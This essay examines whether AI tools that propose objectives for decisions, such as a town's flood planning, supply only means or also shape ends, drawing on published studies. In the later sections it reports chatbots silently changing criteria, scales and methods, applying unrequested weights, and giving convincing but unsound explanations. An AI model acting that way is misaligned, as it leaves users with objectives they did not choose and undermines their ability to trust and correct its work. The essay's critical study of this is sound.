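| Asks questions | Answers them and checks the resulting list |
| Proposes a list | Approves, edits or rejects it |
| Frames the whole problem | Says only that the town keeps flooding |

### Using the council's list, or asking for one

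When the council writes the objectives and defines the measures, the AI supplies only means. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in medicine. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for how far a donated liver should travel. They recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and how ill the recipients were, then plotted the trade-offs and left the choice of rule to policymakers. Someone other than the software had to decide that those outcomes mattered.

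The case is less clear when an objective has no defined measure. In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) chose nine quality-of-life criteria for local climate policies, including "community strengthening", and asked the language model GPT-4 to score each policy on each criterion. The resulting ranking roughly agreed with one based on scores from members of their own lab. But community strengthening has no unit, so even with the prompt's description, scoring one policy 3 and another 5 requires some idea of what makes a community stronger. An AI that fills in such scores is therefore helping to define the objective, even though people wrote the list. Bina and colleagues suggest that policymakers should perhaps not judge effects on well-being without consulting representatives of the public, and they offer GPT-4's scores only as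 a starting point for deliberation.

An AI that asks questions can also stay within the instrumental view. It might use Keeney's questions, such as why a high wall matters, and write down the answers for the councillor to correct. The list then consists of things she said. The AI still influences the list through its choice of questions, since five questions about property and none about wildlife will probably produce a list about property. It has more influence when it asks "Do you also care about habitat?", which proposes an objective, than when it asks "What else would make a plan unacceptable?", which leaves the councillor to supply one.

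### How good are AI-written lists?

In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Jay Simon and Siebert tested how well AI systems propose objectives. They chose six papers in which experts had worked out the objectives for an organizational or policy decision. The subjects were evacuating large buildings, assessing junior soldiers, military energy use, cybersecurity, self-driving cars and early drug development. For each decision, they gave a language model a one-sentence request and, separately, a longer prompt that explained Keeney's nine properties of a good list of objectives and asked for fundamental objectives, not means. They described each problem in their own words to make the model less likely to draw on the published paper.

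Both researchers separately rated all 12 lists on the nine properties, from 1 to 7. They then discussed the problems and the properties, revised a few ratings and agreed on joint scores. At least one author of each original paper reviewed the joint scores, which led to some adjustments.

| Property | Median score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Understandable | 6.25 |
| Controllable | 5 |
| Measurable | 5 |
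| Operational | 5 |
| Essential | 3 |
| Nonredundant | 3 |
| Complete | 2.75 |
| Decomposable | 2.75 |
| Concise | 2 |

The lists did well on most properties of individual objectives but badly on properties of the whole list. For building evacuation, each prompt produced 20 objectives, but none covered risks to responders, effects on friends and relatives, or the operation of the property. The lists for self-driving cars omitted speed and comfort. The most complete lists were for military energy, which scored 6 and 5.5 on completeness, and drug development, which both scored 5. Simon and Siebert suggest that the energy lists may have done well because the experts had taken their objectives from public documents, which the model may also have been trained on. The model would not have this advantage for a town whose concerns nobody has published.

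The longer prompt helped very little. It raised 15 of the 54 scores, ten of them by only half a point, and lowered six. The model also kept listing means objectives despite the prompt's instruction not to.

Simon and Siebert improved the prompts for two of the problems by adding Keeney's devices for helping people think of objectives, such as writing a wish list for an ideal option, and an expert critique of the model's first answer. With both, the model produced lists of only six objectives with much less repetition. This improved conciseness more than completeness. The conciseness score rose from 2 to 4.5 for cybersecurity and from 2 to 5 for drug development, while completeness rose from 3 to 4 for cybersecurity and fell from 5 to 4.5 for drug development. Keeney's devices also lose much of their purpose when a model answers them, because an analyst can learn what the council wants from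 a wish list only if the council wrote it.

Every list that Simon and Siebert scored in the paper came from GPT-4o Mini, although INFORMS names four AI tools in its announcement of the study. GPT-4o Mini is a small model, so these scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 can do. Simon and Siebert ran some of the prompts on other tools and found broadly similar results, except that Gemini produced shorter lists. They didn't rate the experts' published lists on the same scale, so the scores don't measure how the AI's lists compare with the experts'. They also judged completeness largely by comparison with those published lists, which could have gaps.

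### Dividing the work

Simon and Siebert recommend combining people and AI in four steps:

1. People write their own list before seeing any suggestions, so that the AI's list doesn't anchor them. The AI then produces a separate list.
2. People merge the two lists, keeping only objectives that are essential and not redundant.
3. The AI improves the wording of individual objectives. People then shorten the list and make sure that each objective can be assessed separately.
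4. People check the whole list against the decision.

They demonstrate the steps on the military energy problem, starting from an invented human list of nine objectives. Two of these, "maximize domestic energy jobs" and "minimize political friction", disappear when the analysts merge the lists. A third, "minimize energy consumption", is kept, but the AI rewords it as "minimize total energy use without reducing mission capability". The AI had been prompted for objectives that were easier to understand and measure, but it added a condition. A plan that saved a lot of energy with a slight loss of capability could be on the Pareto front under the original wording, but might not be allowed under the new one.

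The analysts then shortened the phrase to "maximize mission capability" because other objectives already covered the effects of energy use. Each change had a reason, but together the changes turned an objective about using less energy into one about military capability. An official who approved only the final list would not know this. The human list was hypothetical, so nobody's actual aims were lost, but the demonstration shows how people and AI can change an objective together without either intending to replace it.

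### What approval can catch

An instrumentalist can reply that the council is free to reject whatever the AI proposes. This is a good reply for objectives on the list. If the AI proposes "attract more tourists" and the council doesn't care about tourism, a councillor can cross it out.

A missing objective is harder to notice than a bad one on the list. Most of the lists were rated easy to understand but far from complete. Somebody who reads 20 clear and mostly sensible objectives for evacuating a building has little reason to ask whether the list leaves out firefighters.

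Suppose habitat matters to a councillor, but the AI has an even chance of listing it and she has an even chance of thinking of it herself. People forget about half of their objectives when they list them unaided. If the two chances are independent, both will miss habitat a quarter of the time. But language models learn from what people write, so they may omit the same things people do. Simon and Siebert cite research in which language models shared human biases about which details to pass on. If the AI and the councillor always forget the same objectives, both will miss habitat half the time, and her approval adds no protection. Reading the AI's list first might even make her less likely to think of habitat, as seems to have happened when Bond and colleagues showed students sample objectives.

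Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CritLens*, try to expose omissions with evidence from outside the model. The user states a goal, and the language model GPT-5.2 drafts criteria and weights. The software then shows which customer reviews are not covered by any criterion, and the user can add criteria, delete them or change the weights. In one case study, a procurement manager was choosing printers for people who work from home. The model's 15 detailed criteria covered 59.1 percent of the review excerpts. The uncovered excerpts included a cluster about clogged printheads, so the manager added "printhead reliability", which moved the second-ranked printer into first place. GPT-5.2 is newer than the model Simon and Siebert scored, but it also missed something a specialist wanted to include, and approving its first list would have given a different ranking.

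Reviews include only what reviewers write about. In another case study, a user choosing Paris hotels for a business trip deleted four of the model's criteria, including distance to meetings, because no review mentioned them. Wu and colleagues call such criteria "hallucinated", but executives with three days in Paris probably do care how far away their meetings are, and hotel guests can't review the distance to somebody else's meeting. Similarly, a council that checked its list against complaints from its own residents would learn little about the village downstream.

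Even a council that approves the right objectives may overlook how the AI measures them. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025) asked the chatbots ChatGPT and DeepSeek to help a hypothetical buyer choose an electric car in Slovenia for up to 35,000 euros. They used DEX, a method that replaces numbers and weights with verbal scales and rules. DeepSeek suggested a price scale that rated anything above 34,000 euros as high, 30,000 to 34,000 as medium, and anything lower as low.

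DeepSeek's price scale can change which cars are dominated. Two of the cars in the experiment were a BYD with a 43 kWh battery, at 22,990 euros, and an Opel with a 54 kWh battery, at 28,490 euros. If the objectives are a low price and a large battery, neither car dominates the other when the buyer measures price in euros. On DeepSeek's scale both prices are "low", so the Opel dominates the BYD although it costs 5,500 euros more. A buyer who had approved "purchase price" as an objective might not notice that the cheaper car had been eliminated. DEX doesn't compute Pareto fronts, so this is only an illustration.

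An AI that proposes a list of objectives therefore supplies more than means when the council approves the list without knowing what it leaves out or how it measures things. These studies don't show how often suggestions also change what people consider relevant. Simon and Siebert worry about anchoring and uncritical acceptance but test neither. The eight students who tried CritLens gave it 4.13 out of 5 for helping them identify criteria, but without a control group, nobody knows which criteria they would have chosen without it. A better experiment would randomly assign residents to see either no list or one of two AI-written lists, identical except that only one includes habitat, and ask them a week later what matters to them.

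### Framing the problem without the council

In the remaining case, the council says only that the town keeps flooding, and the AI does all of the framing and returns a Pareto front. The AI hasn't set any weights, but the wetland plan that some people wanted is excluded before the council can weigh anything. If somebody with a stake in the decision could reasonably reject the AI's list of objectives, the AI has made part of the decision.

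An instrumentalist could answer that the council supplied an end, to stop the flooding, and that everything else is a means to it. But deciding whose damage counts is part of specifying that end, just as deciding what makes a good retirement is part of specifying the teacher's.

Some systems leave even less to people. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had language models carry out an entire analysis by naming the criteria, comparing them in pairs to produce weights, and picking an answer. The researchers tested this on legal questions and compared the models' criteria with ones that groups of law students had written.

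With GPT-4o-mini, putting all the instructions in one prompt raised accuracy from 73.3 to 78.3 percent, or three more correct answers out of 60. A version that took the model through the steps one at a time was only 70.0 percent accurate, even though an AI judge found its criteria closest to the students' in 40 of 75 cases, compared with 13 for the single prompt. More human-like criteria therefore did not necessarily lead to better answers. Han and colleagues could discover this because the legal questions had an answer key, but a council has none for its flood plans, so it can't check an AI's framing by seeing whether the result is correct.

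An AI may also assign weights to criteria without being asked. In the car experiment, ChatGPT reported that it had combined cost, capability and responsibility with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The user had not chosen those weights, and the method called for rules instead. Bohanec and colleagues found that the chatbots often changed the criteria, scales, rules or method of evaluation from one prompt to the next without saying so. They strongly recommend chatbots for collecting criteria, which they call the most important contribution of language models to this kind of analysis. They advise against using them to set preferences, except for initial ideas, or to carry out the evaluation.

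### Typical wishes and human advisers

Another defence of the instrumental view is that an AI has no ends of its own to impose. It has learned from the writing of many people, so its list of objectives only reflects what people care about. This is plausible for common concerns, and Simon and Siebert found most of the objectives in their study reasonable individually.

But the council needs to know what its own town cares about. Bohanec and colleagues warn that a chatbot's preferences are generalizations from many sources and may differ substantially from the user's. A list based on what towns usually want would probably include property damage, but it could easily omit the riverside path where this town holds its summer fair. Records of people's choices don't solve the problem either, because they don't show why people made them. Wang points out that somebody who chose Lisbon over Barcelona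 for a holiday may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and come to prefer Lisbon after thinking about it.

Human advisers also propose objectives. Consultants arrive with standard lists, and the engineers on the Delaware chose dissolved oxygen without help from a computer. Anyone who thinks a consultant's list supplies only means should say the same about an identical list from an AI. Equally, if the engineers helped make the decision about the Delaware, an AI that chose the same measure would have done so too. This comparison is a good argument against treating AI as a special case, but it doesn't show that either kind of adviser supplies only means.

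A council can ask a consultant why habitat is missing and hold her to the answer, but Bohanec and colleagues found that some of the chatbots' convincing explanations proved unsound on examination. A blind spot in a popular model could also affect every town that uses it, rather than just one consultant's clients. Asking a second chatbot may not help much, since Simon and Siebert saw similar weaknesses in several tools.

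However, many small towns would have no consultant. Keeney said of the two evacuation lists that "both lists are better than most individuals could create", although he didn't think either was fit for a proper analysis. For a councillor working alone, the AI's list may be a large improvement even if it gives the AI some influence over her ends.

### Hard choices

So far the AI has left the final choice to the council. Wang considers an AI agent that has to make the choice itself. Some choices are hard because neither option is better, yet the two are not equally good. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. The classic example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home to look after his mother.

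Philosophers use a small improvement to tell incommensurable options from equal ones. Suppose a councillor has no preference between minor repairs and the wall, and the builder then cuts the wall's price by 100,000 euros. If the plans were exactly equal before, she should now prefer the wall, so if she still has no preference, they were incommensurable.

Wang argues that agents built on multi-objective optimization can't make this distinction. Such an agent may combine its objectives into a single score, in which case one option must score higher or the two must be equal. Or it may compute a Pareto front, which includes both minor repairs and the wall whether the councillor is indifferent between them, finds them incommensurable, or strongly prefers one. In Wang's most extreme example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be Pareto optimal. The discount on the wall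 doesn't help, because both plans stay on the front.

This limitation does little harm while the AI only shows the councillors a Pareto front, because they can recognize a hard choice and discuss it. But an agent that has to act will choose by some score, and so treat a question as settled when people would have wanted to think about it.

Wang sketches a possible solution, though he hasn't tested it. The agent would use several scores, each with a different acceptable set of weights, and would have a preference only when all the scores agreed. Suppose the council considers both 5 million and 8 million euros acceptable as p, its price for avoiding one million a year of damage. The totals are then:

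| Plan | Total at p = 5 | Total at p = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A, minor repairs | 55 | 82 |
| B, a wall | 60 | 72 |
| C, a reservoir | 90 | 96 |

Minor repairs have the lowest total at p = 5 and the wall has the lowest at p = 8, so the agent would report a hard choice. It would still do so if the wall were a million euros cheaper, because at p = 5 minor repairs would total 55 and the wall 59. If the acceptable values of p were 8 and 15 instead, the wall would have the lowest total at both and the choice would be easy.

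The solution suggests that the limitation comes from a common design and could be fixed. But somebody still has to decide which weights are acceptable. All the scores also use the same list of objectives, so if that list omits habitat, an agent could classify the choice as easy when the residents would find it hard.

Wang thinks that resolving a hard choice is more difficult for an AI than identifying one. An agent can always pick an option by tossing a coin, but it would still have no preference. To resolve the choice, it has to come to prefer one option through deliberation. People do this partly by reconsidering their ends, so an AI would have to change its own objectives. According to Wang, no known technology lets an AI do this as autonomously as people do, since systems that modify their own goals still follow procedures that people designed. He is also unsure whether anyone should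 build such an AI, because its objectives could drift away from people's and become harder to interpret, and people may want to make some trade-offs themselves.

An AI that resolved the council's dilemma in this way would supply more than means, because it would be revising ends during the analysis, as the constructive view expects the council to do. Wang allows that his argument may not apply directly to language models, because they give advice about options without optimizing over them. The chatbots in the car experiment did change their criteria along the way, though through inconsistency rather than deliberation. Wang wouldn't count that as resolving anything, but it still leaves users with objectives they didn't choose.

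### Conditions for an instrumental role

The most important condition is that the people with authority over the decision set the list of objectives. They should write a first version before seeing the AI's suggestions, then decide on each suggestion separately, including any measure or constraint that comes with it. A suggestion should enter the list only if somebody adopts it, and a lack of objections should not count as adoption. Whoever adopts it should be accountable, including to people outside the town who could lose from the decision.

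The council also has to know what the AI did. The system should mark which objectives it suggested and list the plans it removed, naming the plan that dominated each one. It can also recompute the front, leaving out each objective it suggested in turn. If the AI had suggested counting displaced homes, for instance, the council would see that the wetland is on the front only because of that objective and would know to discuss it carefully. Disclosure can't reveal an objective that neither the AI nor the council has thought of, which is another reason to keep dominated plans in the table.

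Finally, the council has to be able to reverse the AI's choices, so it needs to keep the data on every plan in order to change the list of objectives and compute a new front. The list should also stay fixed until the council changes it. Bohanec and colleagues suggest letting a chatbot draft the criteria and scales, exporting them to a file, and doing the rest of the work in specialized software, where the chatbot can no longer alter them. The council should try other lists before it signs a building contract, because recomputing a front takes far less work than taking down a wall.

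Some decisions happen too quickly for anyone to approve a list of objectives each time. A self-driving car, as Wang describes it, repeatedly chooses its path by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, position in the lane and energy use. Engineers set the weights using test scenarios, and he says nobody claims that the results are a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk. Passengers and pedestrians can't review these choices while the car is moving, so a public authority would have to examine the objectives and weights before the car goes on the road and be able to make the manufacturer change them.
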